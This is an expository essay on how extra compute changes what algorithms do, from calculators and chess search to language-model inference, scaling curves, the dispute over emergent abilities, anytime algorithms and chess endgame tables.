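# Which kinds of algorithms gain qualitatively new behaviour from additional compute

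## What it means to give an algorithm more compute

Algorithms differ in what they gain from additional computation. A program that adds up a column of figures gives the same total on a fast machine as on a slow one. A chess program that examines a thousand times as many positions usually picks a better move. Some of today's language models can solve certain mathematics problems only if they first write out pages of working. Predicting what a larger computer will make possible therefore requires knowing which programs produce better results with more computation.

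In *Computers and Intractability*, Garey and Johnson (1979) describe algorithms as "general, step-by-step procedures for solving problems", and say that an algorithm solves a problem only if it produces a correct solution for every case. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A program that usually finds a fairly short trip does not solve it. By that standard, the chess programs and language models in use solve very little, since their moves and answers are often good but sometimes wrong. More computation can therefore improve their answers, which it could not do if those answers were already guaranteed to be correct.

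Compute is the total number of elementary operations (additions, multiplications, comparisons) that a computation performs, regardless of how fast it performs them. A faster chip performs more operations per second, a longer run on the same chip performs more in total, and a thousand chips in parallel perform a thousand times as many as one in the same time, provided the work can be split up.

### A calculator, a chess program and a language model

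A pocket calculator follows a short fixed procedure and stops. A chess program looks ahead to positions the game might reach and estimates how likely each is to lead to a win, as *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) explains. The possible continuations form a tree, and the program plays the move whose branch it rates best.

A language model is a neural network, which does arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network, so a forward pass on a hard question takes about as much compute as one on an easy question of the same length.

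A language model takes in text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A forward pass through the network yields a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs another pass. In a plain design, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network with ten billion parameters performs about twenty billion operations for every token it writes. People therefore often count a language model's compute in tokens. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the same loop produces both the intermediate thinking and the final reply of Claude, the company's language model.

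### Four meanings of "more compute"

If each of these three systems gets a thousand times more compute, what happens depends on how the extra compute is used. People discussing the subject often shift between meanings of "more compute".

More compute may only make **the same run finish faster**. A calculator's answer already seems instantaneous, so a person wouldn't notice the speed-up. Soon after 1950, Alan Turing devised a chess algorithm that no machine of the day could run. A person had to work through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move to consider consequences two moves ahead. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2017 computer would need less than five milliseconds, which is at least 180,000 times faster, to arrive at the same move. A language model on faster chips likewise produces the same reply sooner, apart from random variation in which tokens it picks.

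People rarely pocket the saved time, though. The textbook chapter *Growth rates* imagines someone who used to sort 10,000 records over lunch. Given a machine ten times faster, this person does not come back from lunch early but sorts 100,000 records instead. So more compute can also mean that **larger inputs become affordable**, and how much larger depends on how steeply an algorithm's work grows with the size of its input. Garey and Johnson tabulate the effect of a thousandfold faster computer on the largest problem that fits into an hour:

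| Operations needed for an input of size n | Largest input now | Largest input with 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| n | N | 1,000 × N |
| n² | N | 31.6 × N |
| n³ | N | 10 × N |
| n⁵ | N | 3.98 × N |
| 2ⁿ | N | N + 9.97 |
| 3ⁿ | N | N + 6.29 |

Each entry follows from one line of algebra. If an algorithm does n² operations on an input of size n, a thousandfold increase in operations multiplies the n it can handle by the square root of 1,000, or 31.6. If it does 2ⁿ operations, the same increase adds log₂ 1,000, or about ten, to n, whatever n was before. At a microsecond per operation, a 2ⁿ algorithm takes 366 centuries on an input of size 60, and more than 36 years on a machine a thousand times faster.

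School multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit products, so with a thousand times the compute, a calculator that handles 8 digits could handle about 250 in the same time. Chess has one standard board, so its input cannot grow. For language models, a larger input is a longer text or a whole body of program code, and thousandfold increases are already common. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that agentic coding, in which a model works through a software project over many steps, uses about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code. Most of the cost comes from text that the model has to read.

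The table describes only worst cases. Garey and Johnson point out that the simplex method, a standard technique for planning problems, takes exponential time in the worst case but usually runs quickly in practice.

A third possibility is to let the system **work on the same input for longer**. The calculator cannot use the extra time, because it has already finished, and 999 parts in a thousand of its allowance go unused. The chess program can look further ahead. If each player had ten possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead would take 10,000 evaluations and looking six turns ahead would take a million, so a thousand times more compute lets it look three turns further. The compute needed grows exponentially, as in the last rows of the table, but the benefit here is a better-informed choice in a position the program could already handle. Computer scientists call a program "anytime"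 if its user can stop it at any moment and its answer tends to improve with running time.

Language models now have a similar setting. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* that users of that model can choose low, medium or high effort for each task. The choice doesn't change the model's weights. In an example from Anthropic, the model generated roughly seven times as many tokens from the same prompt at high effort.

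Raising a model's token budget does not always increase the compute it uses. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports how several models did on four sets of competition mathematics problems with budgets of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens per problem. Qwen-3.6-Plus rose from 55.9% to 80.0% on average. Gemini-3-Flash rose only from 90.4% to 91.4%, because it used about 4,800 tokens per problem under either budget. On AIME, the hardest of the four sets for Qwen, Qwen averaged 15,472 tokens under the smaller budget and got 10.0% right, against 56.7% under the larger one. An average so close to the limit suggests that many attempts ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. If so, part of the improvement came from removing the cut-off and is weak evidence of deeper reasoning.

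Working longer can lower a model's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes a coding benchmark on which Opus 5 did worse at its maximum effort setting. The benchmark's developer expected this because the test penalises unnecessary changes to code. In one example, the model fixed a fault at low effort by changing a single character. At a much higher setting, it fixed the same fault but also rewrote 34 surrounding lines. This counts as a failure of extra compute only if the user didn't want the rewrite.

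Finally, someone can **train the system for longer**. Training adjusts a network's parameters, over an enormous number of small steps, so that its outputs fit data or win games. It happens once, before anyone uses the system, and changes the algorithm that users later run. A calculator has nothing to train. Chess programs vary in how much they rely on training. Engineers wrote much of the chess knowledge in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero, twenty years later, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Language models depend on training for nearly everything they can do, and their errors tend to fall with training compute according to a power law.

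Regulators first focused on training compute. According to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to define general-purpose models with systemic risk. Such a threshold does not count inference compute, which is spent on a particular problem once the model is in use. Training and inference compute can partly replace each other. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) summarises experiments in which smaller models competed with larger ones when given enough inference compute per question.

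### Sutton's thesis

Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) still frames much of this debate. Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on machines that learn by trial and error, describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then flattens out, and a breakthrough eventually comes from a more general method that uses far more computation. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily in this way". Search generates many candidate moves, plans or answers and chooses among them by some test. Learning sets a system's parameters from data or experience instead of by hand.

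Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, deep search beat programs built on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go two decades later, with learning by self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. The falling price of computation drove all four changes. It let chess programs work longer on each position and let networks train longer, so the essay's evidence groups together two quite different uses of compute.

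In his reply to Sutton, the physicist Michael Nielsen considers Deep Blue a hybrid of knowledge and search. It evaluated about 200 million positions a second, but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. Nielsen also objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no time scale, so the claim that general methods win in the end can't be used to predict what will work in the next five years. Nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator or an operating system, and Nielsen adds that human insight into algorithms has contributed far more than faster hardware to factoring large whole numbers.

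Nielsen anticipates that a defender of Sutton could answer that calculators are not AI, and calls this defining the problem away. That seems fair up to a point, but the calculator still shows a limit on where Sutton's thesis could apply. When people already know an exact procedure that takes little compute, search and learning cannot improve the answer. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) accepts that scale is necessary but argues that it is not enough to explain recent progress or guide what comes next.

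The least supported word in the thesis is probably "arbitrarily". Sutton's history supports the claim that, at certain dates, methods with more compute overtook methods with more built-in knowledge. It does not show how the performance of a single search program or learning method changes with ten, a hundred or a thousand times more compute, or whether the improvement stops at some point. Finding out requires measuring each algorithm separately.

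### Reading the measurements

Most such measurements appear as a scaling curve, which plots performance against compute, usually with compute on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on that axis represent equal multiplications rather than equal additions, so the steps from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 have the same width. Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that linear gains in performance went with exponential growth in computing power. On a logarithmic axis that pattern is a straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain in performance, but takes ten times as much additional compute as the previous one.

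For games the vertical axis is usually Elo, a rating scale named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It ties a difference in ratings to an expected score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula, which for a player rated d points above the opponent comes to:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

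Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. If one player leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and that player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. The stronger player should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games. Only the rating difference affects this figure, so a 200-point gap gives the same expected score for two beginners as for two champions.

In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 between chess programs, and found it largely accurate. The weaker player did somewhat better than predicted in games between humans, as did the stronger one in games between programs.

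For chess programs from 1957 to 2019, Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power corresponded to 242 more Elo points. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would correspond to 726 points and, by the Elo formula, an expected score of about 98.5% against the lower-rated program. These figures don't measure what one program gains from more compute, because later programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in strength to computing power, but they also cite a study in which a modern chess algorithm would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer of 1994. Software had evidently improved a great deal in the same years, and a correlation across programs cannot cleanly separate its effect from that of computing power.

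The choice of scale also affects whether a curve seems to level off. The percentage of problems solved cannot pass 100, so its curve must flatten near the top even if harder problems would show that the system is still improving. Elo has no fixed maximum, but draws can also hide a difference between programs. Berg found that among equally rated programs the share of drawn games ranged from 46% to 84% and rose with their rating. If two programs draw every game against each other, those games produce no rating difference, however much more compute one of them used.

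## What counts as qualitatively new behaviour

The choice of scale on a graph can also make a curve seem to jump. Deciding whether extra compute has produced something new or only more of the same therefore requires a criterion that doesn't depend on how the results are plotted. At least four such criteria are in use, and they classify ordinary cases differently.

The simplest definition of qualitatively new behaviour, that a system solves a task it did not solve with any smaller compute budget, is too broad. It would count a faster machine sorting a longer list in the same amount of time, even though the program follows the same steps as before and the compute it needed was predictable.

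Other people look for a new strategy. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Single-layer networks added perfectly at the trained lengths but failed at 40 digits, however wide they were. Some deeper networks got the 40-digit sums right, presumably because they had learned a more general method. That difference is real, but the researchers found it only by testing sums longer than those in training, so identifying a new strategy still depended on checking what the networks could solve. A new strategy may also produce the same answers as the old one, only with less work.

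Many discussions identify qualitatively new behaviour by a jump in a score, but whether a score jumps depends on how it is calculated. An improvement can also be smooth throughout and still cross a practical threshold, as when machine translation becomes good enough to publish without an editor.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer terms for describing how language models improve. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on a task within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve such a task. The paper reports that newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability.

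Behaviour is clearly new only when a system gains reach, meaning it can solve problems it could not solve before. Greater efficiency lets a system produce the same answers with fewer resources, and greater reliability lets it produce them more often. But a user who can check answers can already make up for low reliability by running the system several times. If it succeeds 30% of the time, seven independent attempts will produce at least one success 92% of the time.

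The line between reach and reliability is less firm than the definitions suggest. With five runs per task, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 2% chance of passing the two-run bar, and one that succeeds half the time has an 81% chance. A large enough gain in reliability on a very hard task therefore counts as a gain in reach. This seems unavoidable, since no practical number of runs can distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a million runs. Random guessing on four-option questions would also pass the bar 37% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from one of their benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, but they let each run submit up to 999 answers and counted it as a success if any was right. Their measure shows that a model can produce a correct answer, but not that it can recognise which of its answers is correct.

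Reach also depends on the budget. A task that takes two million tokens is out of reach on a budget of one million, but halving the tokens it needs makes it possible. Better efficiency can therefore produce new behaviour at a fixed budget.

A model's average reliability on the tasks it can solve can be misleading, because it can fall even when the model improves on every task. Suppose a model solves ten tasks 90% of the time, and its successor solves those ten 95% of the time and ten harder ones 40% of the time. Average reliability on solvable tasks falls from 90% to 67.5%. McFadyen and colleagues had the same problem when comparing efficiency, because newly solved tasks tend to need more tokens, and they repeated their comparison on tasks that all the models could solve.

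### How steady improvement looks sudden

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 50 steps, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of finishing from 0.5% to 60%. A tester who scores only finished tasks would see the system go from useless to fairly useful, even though its success rate on single steps rose by only nine percentage points.

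Now suppose, purely for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate on a single step:

| Compute | Success on one step | Success on all 50 steps | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 100 | 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 10,000 | 98.75% | 53% | 55 |
| 100,000 | 99.4% | 73% | 111 |

In the middle of the table, the same system shows diminishing returns on single steps but rapid improvement on whole tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula used for the last column. Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives n = ln s / ln p. For a 50% success rate and a small error rate e = 1 − p, n is close to 0.69/e, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

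The derivation assumes that p stays constant and that the system never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption holds for real language models, as Sinha and colleagues show with a deliberately simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier conversation, accuracy on later turns fell, so mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Models that can notice and correct a mistake will do better than the formula implies. The formula shows how a smooth change can look abrupt, but it predicts the performance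 of any particular model poorly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The definition adapts an idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", that quantitative changes in a system can produce qualitative changes in how it behaves. "Larger" refers to training compute and number of parameters. The later dispute over emergence therefore concerns longer training and bigger networks, but the same criteria apply to other uses of additional compute.

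Their evidence came from published tests, many of which gave the model a few worked examples before a new question. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

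Word in Context, a test of word meaning, is probably the most telling case. GPT-3's scores stayed flat as the models grew, and even the largest model failed, so its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective. That suspicion proved wrong when Google's PaLM passed without the redesign they had suggested, after about eight times as much training compute as the largest GPT-3.

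The model size at which an ability appears varies between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. The description "absent from smaller models" therefore holds only for models built and trained in a particular way.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that such jumps come from the choice of score. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss falls smoothly as models grow. They assume it follows (c/N)ᵃ, where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. The chance of getting one token right is roughly e^(−loss), and the chance of getting n tokens right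 is e^(−n × loss), which is pⁿ again.

Multiplying the loss by n has the same effect as dividing N by n^(1/a), so on a logarithmic axis a longer answer shifts the accuracy curve to the right without making it steeper. If a is 0.5, a five-token answer needs 25 times as many parameters as a one-token answer for the same accuracy. The apparent jump also depends partly on sparse measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, and the two largest differed 26-fold in size. A small test can also miss a low success rate. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about 61% of the time.

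Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3's multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped as the models grew when only a completely correct answer counted. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also produced the same effect deliberately in image-compressing networks. The networks' error shrank steadily with size, but counting only the images with an error below a cut-off made a new ability seem to appear suddenly.

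For arithmetic this is convincing, because the jump disappeared while the outputs stayed the same. But it does not show that the small models could already add, since an answer with four of five digits right is still a wrong sum. The number of wrong digits can decline smoothly even if models only begin to get whole sums right at a fairly definite size. Schaeffer and colleagues say that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they state explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have real ones.

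### Flat curves under finer scores

A finer score does not always smooth the curve, so the choice of score is not the whole explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of text. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss dropped to about 2.2, whatever the size of the model. For MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams, they also tracked the probability that each model gave to the correct option, a finer score because it can take any value between 0 and 1. This probability also stayed flat until loss reached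 the same point, then rose.

Du and colleagues also re-examined the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Brier scores improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding right ones, so a smooth curve of this kind is weak evidence of a growing ability.

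*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that performance on MMLU and on a test of common sense stayed flat and then rose under a probability-based score, so the choice of score cannot account for every case. Hidden steps might account for some of the rest. If a four-option question takes ten steps inside the network, each succeeding independently with probability p, and the model guesses whenever any step fails, its expected score is p¹⁰ + (1 − p¹⁰)/4. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.70 moves that score only from 25% to 27%, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.95 takes it to 70%. Rescoring the final answer would not recover the early progress, because the partial successes never reach the output. Whether MMLU works like this is an open question, but the possibility means that a flat curve that then rises under a continuous score doesn't prove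 a sudden change inside the model.

Zhao and colleagues report results that complicate both positions. Most studies train one model at each size, but they trained hundreds of small models on the addition task. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters: models that could add the longer numbers and models that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, so a researcher who trained one model per size might see gradual or sudden improvement, depending on chance. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. The clusters appeared abruptly, once networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer (attention heads are the parts that combine information from different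 positions in the text).

The same thing happened when they replaced the last layers of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero and others at 25% or above. The low-scoring copies had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, which makes the result less significant than it sounds, but the difference between the copies was real and not created by the choice of metric. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces similar random jumps during training to changes inside the network.

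Wei and colleagues were right that performance on a given test can stay at chance and then rise with little warning, but they did not establish that the models themselves change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scoring and sparse data are enough to produce such a curve, and that they largely explain the curves for arithmetic. In later work, some of the abruptness remains even with finer scores.

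### Predicting abilities from loss

The word "emergent" also implies that a behaviour was hard to predict, which is separate from how sharply it appeared. Performance can rise sharply but predictably, as in the table above, or surprise people even when it rises gradually. Because loss is easy to extrapolate, many recent papers examine whether it can be used to predict abilities.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports much the same for abilities that appear suddenly in small, controlled models. But these findings don't let us predict what a model will do at a loss that no model has yet reached.

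Performance on downstream tasks does not always improve predictably with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). Only some of the other 28 showed a breakthrough that could count as emergent. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, or was noisy. Results also depend on the experimental set-up, as one common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's.

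Better predictions seem to need information about the particular task. Snell and colleagues took models that were still performing at chance and trained them further on examples of the task. This made the rise above chance appear in weaker models, at a higher loss, and the more examples they used, the earlier it came. They fitted that relationship and extrapolated back to almost no examples to estimate where the rise would come without extra training. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times the training compute of any they had used, which is useful but short of the thousandfold increases discussed earlier.

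In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that cannot yet solve the problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step once it has been given the steps before it. Across 18 models and six hard reasoning tests, rankings based on these measurements had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on general web text. This does not contradict the finding about equal loss, because the 18 models came from different families with different training. In a separate test, the method extrapolated accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of the alternatives. Because it requires a written solution, the method is of little use for problems that neither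 people nor machines have solved.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of models and found that skills appeared in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.81. Models mostly learned tasks that combine several skills after the skills themselves. For simple combinations, the paper also showed that much of a model's progress on a task during training could be predicted without testing the model on it. If this holds for harder tasks, a model that has every skill a task requires but still fails at the task may be close to learning it.

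### When the pass mark is what matters

A smoother score can be better for forecasting and still not matter to a user. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a program that tries to break into a computer either gets in or doesn't. Snell and colleagues make this point about policy, where the quantity of interest may be all-or-nothing.

At a 0.5% success rate on the 50-step task, a user needs about 194 attempts per success, and without a way to check the results cannot tell which attempt to keep. At 60%, a success takes fewer than two attempts on average, so it becomes reasonable to hand over the job even though the system has not changed abruptly. But for a user with an easy and reliable check, 194 attempts may be practical, so the system already had a usable ability on the part of the curve that looked flat.

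### A working definition

Behaviour is qualitatively new at a given budget if, at that budget, the system repeatably solves a task that it does not repeatably solve at any smaller budget, while the task, the test of success and the rest of the system stay the same. "Repeatably" means in at least two independent runs and more often than guessing would. Such a claim covers only the budgets that somebody has tried. For training compute, the comparison is between a system with more training and one with less, both run at the same budget.

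A new strategy counts as qualitatively new behaviour if it lets the algorithm solve tasks it could not solve before, whether performance improves gradually or suddenly as compute increases. Running a fixed procedure to completion on a larger input does not count, because the result and the compute required were determined in advance.

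## Procedures that finish and procedures that refine

The pocket calculator gained nothing from extra time because it had already finished, and the same is true of much ordinary software. Other programs never quite finish and keep improving a single answer, but improving an answer is also different from solving a new problem.

### Answers that more time cannot change

A fixed-output procedure is an algorithm that always gives the same answer to a given input, so more compute only produces that answer sooner. In sorting, a typical example, a list of different numbers has only one ascending order, and every correct program produces it, though the steps can vary. Quicksort picks a number from the list, moves smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right, then sorts each side the same way. Many versions pick the number at random, so two runs can make different comparisons but still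 produce the same list. Exact whole-number arithmetic and table lookups are also fixed-output procedures.

A single forward pass of a trained network is also a procedure that finishes, though less obviously. With its parameters and layers fixed, the network assigns the same next-token probabilities to the same text, apart from small rounding differences between machines. This applies even to networks that plan ahead within a pass, because the plan has to fit into the same layers. A language model can still gain from writing more tokens, since each one takes another pass.

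### Getting closer to one number

A refining procedure brings the same answer closer to a target as it runs longer. The problem defines this target exactly, even if nobody has worked out its value.

Numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve, works like this. The trapezoid rule cuts the area into vertical strips of width h, replaces the curve at the top of each strip with a straight line, and adds up the strips. Take the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1, where the exact area is 1/3. The straight lines lie slightly above the curve, and a short calculation gives the excess in each strip as h³/6. Since there are 1/h strips,

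error = (1/h) × h³/6 = h²/6

| Strips | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.335 | 0.00167 |
| 100 | 0.33335 | 0.0000167 |
| 1,000 | 0.3333335 | 0.000000167 |

Ten times the work cuts the error to a hundredth. For other smooth curves, the error is at most h²/12 times the length of the interval times the largest absolute value of the second derivative, where h is the step width. The second derivative measures how sharply the curve bends.

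Extra compute helps less when there are more variables. An integral over six variables needs a six-dimensional grid, so a thousand times as many points make the spacing only 3.16 times finer and the error ten times smaller. A better rule can also make the extra compute unnecessary. Simpson's rule fits parabolas instead of straight lines, and on this curve it gives exactly 1/3 from three points.

A refining procedure can appear to solve a new task when it only becomes more accurate in a predictable way. The working definition excludes this case, just as it excludes fixed procedures run on larger inputs. For example, if the task is to decide whether the area is less than 0.3334, ten strips give the wrong answer and a hundred give the right one. We can calculate from the error formula, before running the program, that any number of strips above 50 will give the right answer.

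### Anytime algorithms

In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), Dean and Boddy describe a robot that must recognise objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and the objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time to analyse an image and sometimes very little. They wanted programs that could use whatever time was available, and named them "anytime algorithms".

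They described each program by its performance profile, a graph of the value of its answer against the time spent on it. This is a scaling curve for the inference compute spent on one problem. A fixed-output procedure has a "one-shot improvement" profile, in which the answer is worth nothing until the program finishes and has its full value from then on. Other profiles show diminishing returns, where the curve keeps rising but never gets steeper. When several problems with diminishing returns share one processor, a good policy is to give the next slice of time to the problem whose curve is rising fastest.

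Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, distinguishes improvements in an answer's accuracy, certainty and specificity (its level of detail). More computation makes the trapezoid rule's answer more accurate, whereas it makes the answer of the Miller–Rabin test, a standard test for prime numbers, more certain. A number that isn't prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing ten rounds is less than one in a million. If a number passes every round, the answer is still "prime" after the tenth, but there is more reason to trust it than after the first.

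*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguishes interruptible algorithms, which a user can stop without warning, from contract algorithms, which must be given the available time at the start. Using the trapezoid rule with a thousand strips to integrate x² from 0 to 1 is a contract algorithm. If someone stops it halfway, it has added up only the area from 0 to 0.5, which is about 0.04 and useless as an estimate of the full integral, 1/3. Running the rule with 1 strip, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the last complete estimate, makes it interruptible.

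This trick works for any contract algorithm and multiplies the time needed by at most a constant factor. Suppose the runs take 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and the user interrupts just before the last one ends. Almost 15 seconds have passed, and the best available answer comes from the 4-second run. With doubling, the last completed run always accounts for at least about a quarter of the total time. Like a contract algorithm, a language model that states its answer only after pages of working gives no answer if it is interrupted before then.

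An anytime algorithm can keep improving without ever doing anything new. In one of Zilberstein's examples, the quality of an answer after time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where the constant λ sets the speed of improvement. If λ is 1 per second, quality reaches 63% after one second and 99.3% after five. Quality keeps rising after that, but any further compute adds less than one percentage point in total.

An average can also hide which kind of improvement took place. In *Triangle Search* (2023), Lemons, Ruml and colleagues compared anytime programs on problems such as the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Their quality score divides the cost of the best known solution by the cost of the program's solution, and counts an unsolved puzzle as zero. Suppose a program has solved half of the puzzles with a quality of 0.8, for an average of 0.4. If the average rises to 0.5, the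 program may have improved its solutions to the same puzzles to a quality of 1, or it may have solved 62.5% of the puzzles at the old quality. Only the second is a gain in reach. The paper also plots the number of puzzles solved, which shows whether reach has grown.

Even steady improvement takes some care. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial solutions at each step and discards the rest. Lemons and colleagues note that it sometimes returns a worse solution when it keeps more partial solutions.

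### Chess endgames worked out backwards

Endgame tables are harder to classify. For every chess position with a given set of pieces, such a table records whether the side to move wins, draws or loses, and usually how long a win takes. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, describes how programs build them backwards from checkmate:

1. Mark every position in which White has checkmated Black.
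2. Mark every position in which White, to move, can reach a marked position.
3. Mark every position in which Black is to move and every legal move leads to a marked position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing.

If a position remains unmarked, White cannot force a win from it. When a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in a table for fewer pieces, so programmers have to build the tables with fewer pieces first.

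This is a fixed-output procedure. It stops, every entry is exact, and a second run would produce the same table. Its results still surprised experts. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a king and knight seemed able to hold out against a king and two bishops. Later authorities agreed that the defender was safe in any similar position. In 1972 the endgame specialist John Roycroft showed that the bishops could drive the defender out of the corner, but he could not tell whether the defender could then set up the same defence in another corner.

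In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories used a chess computer called Belle to work through every position with these five pieces. *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), in the endgame magazine EG, reports that the bishops win from almost every position, although it can take 66 moves without a capture. One phase of about 23 moves appeared in no book, and EG described its "excruciating slowness and mystery". Queen against two bishops had been accepted as a draw since 1634, but Thompson's tables showed that the queen can win, in one case after 71 moves.

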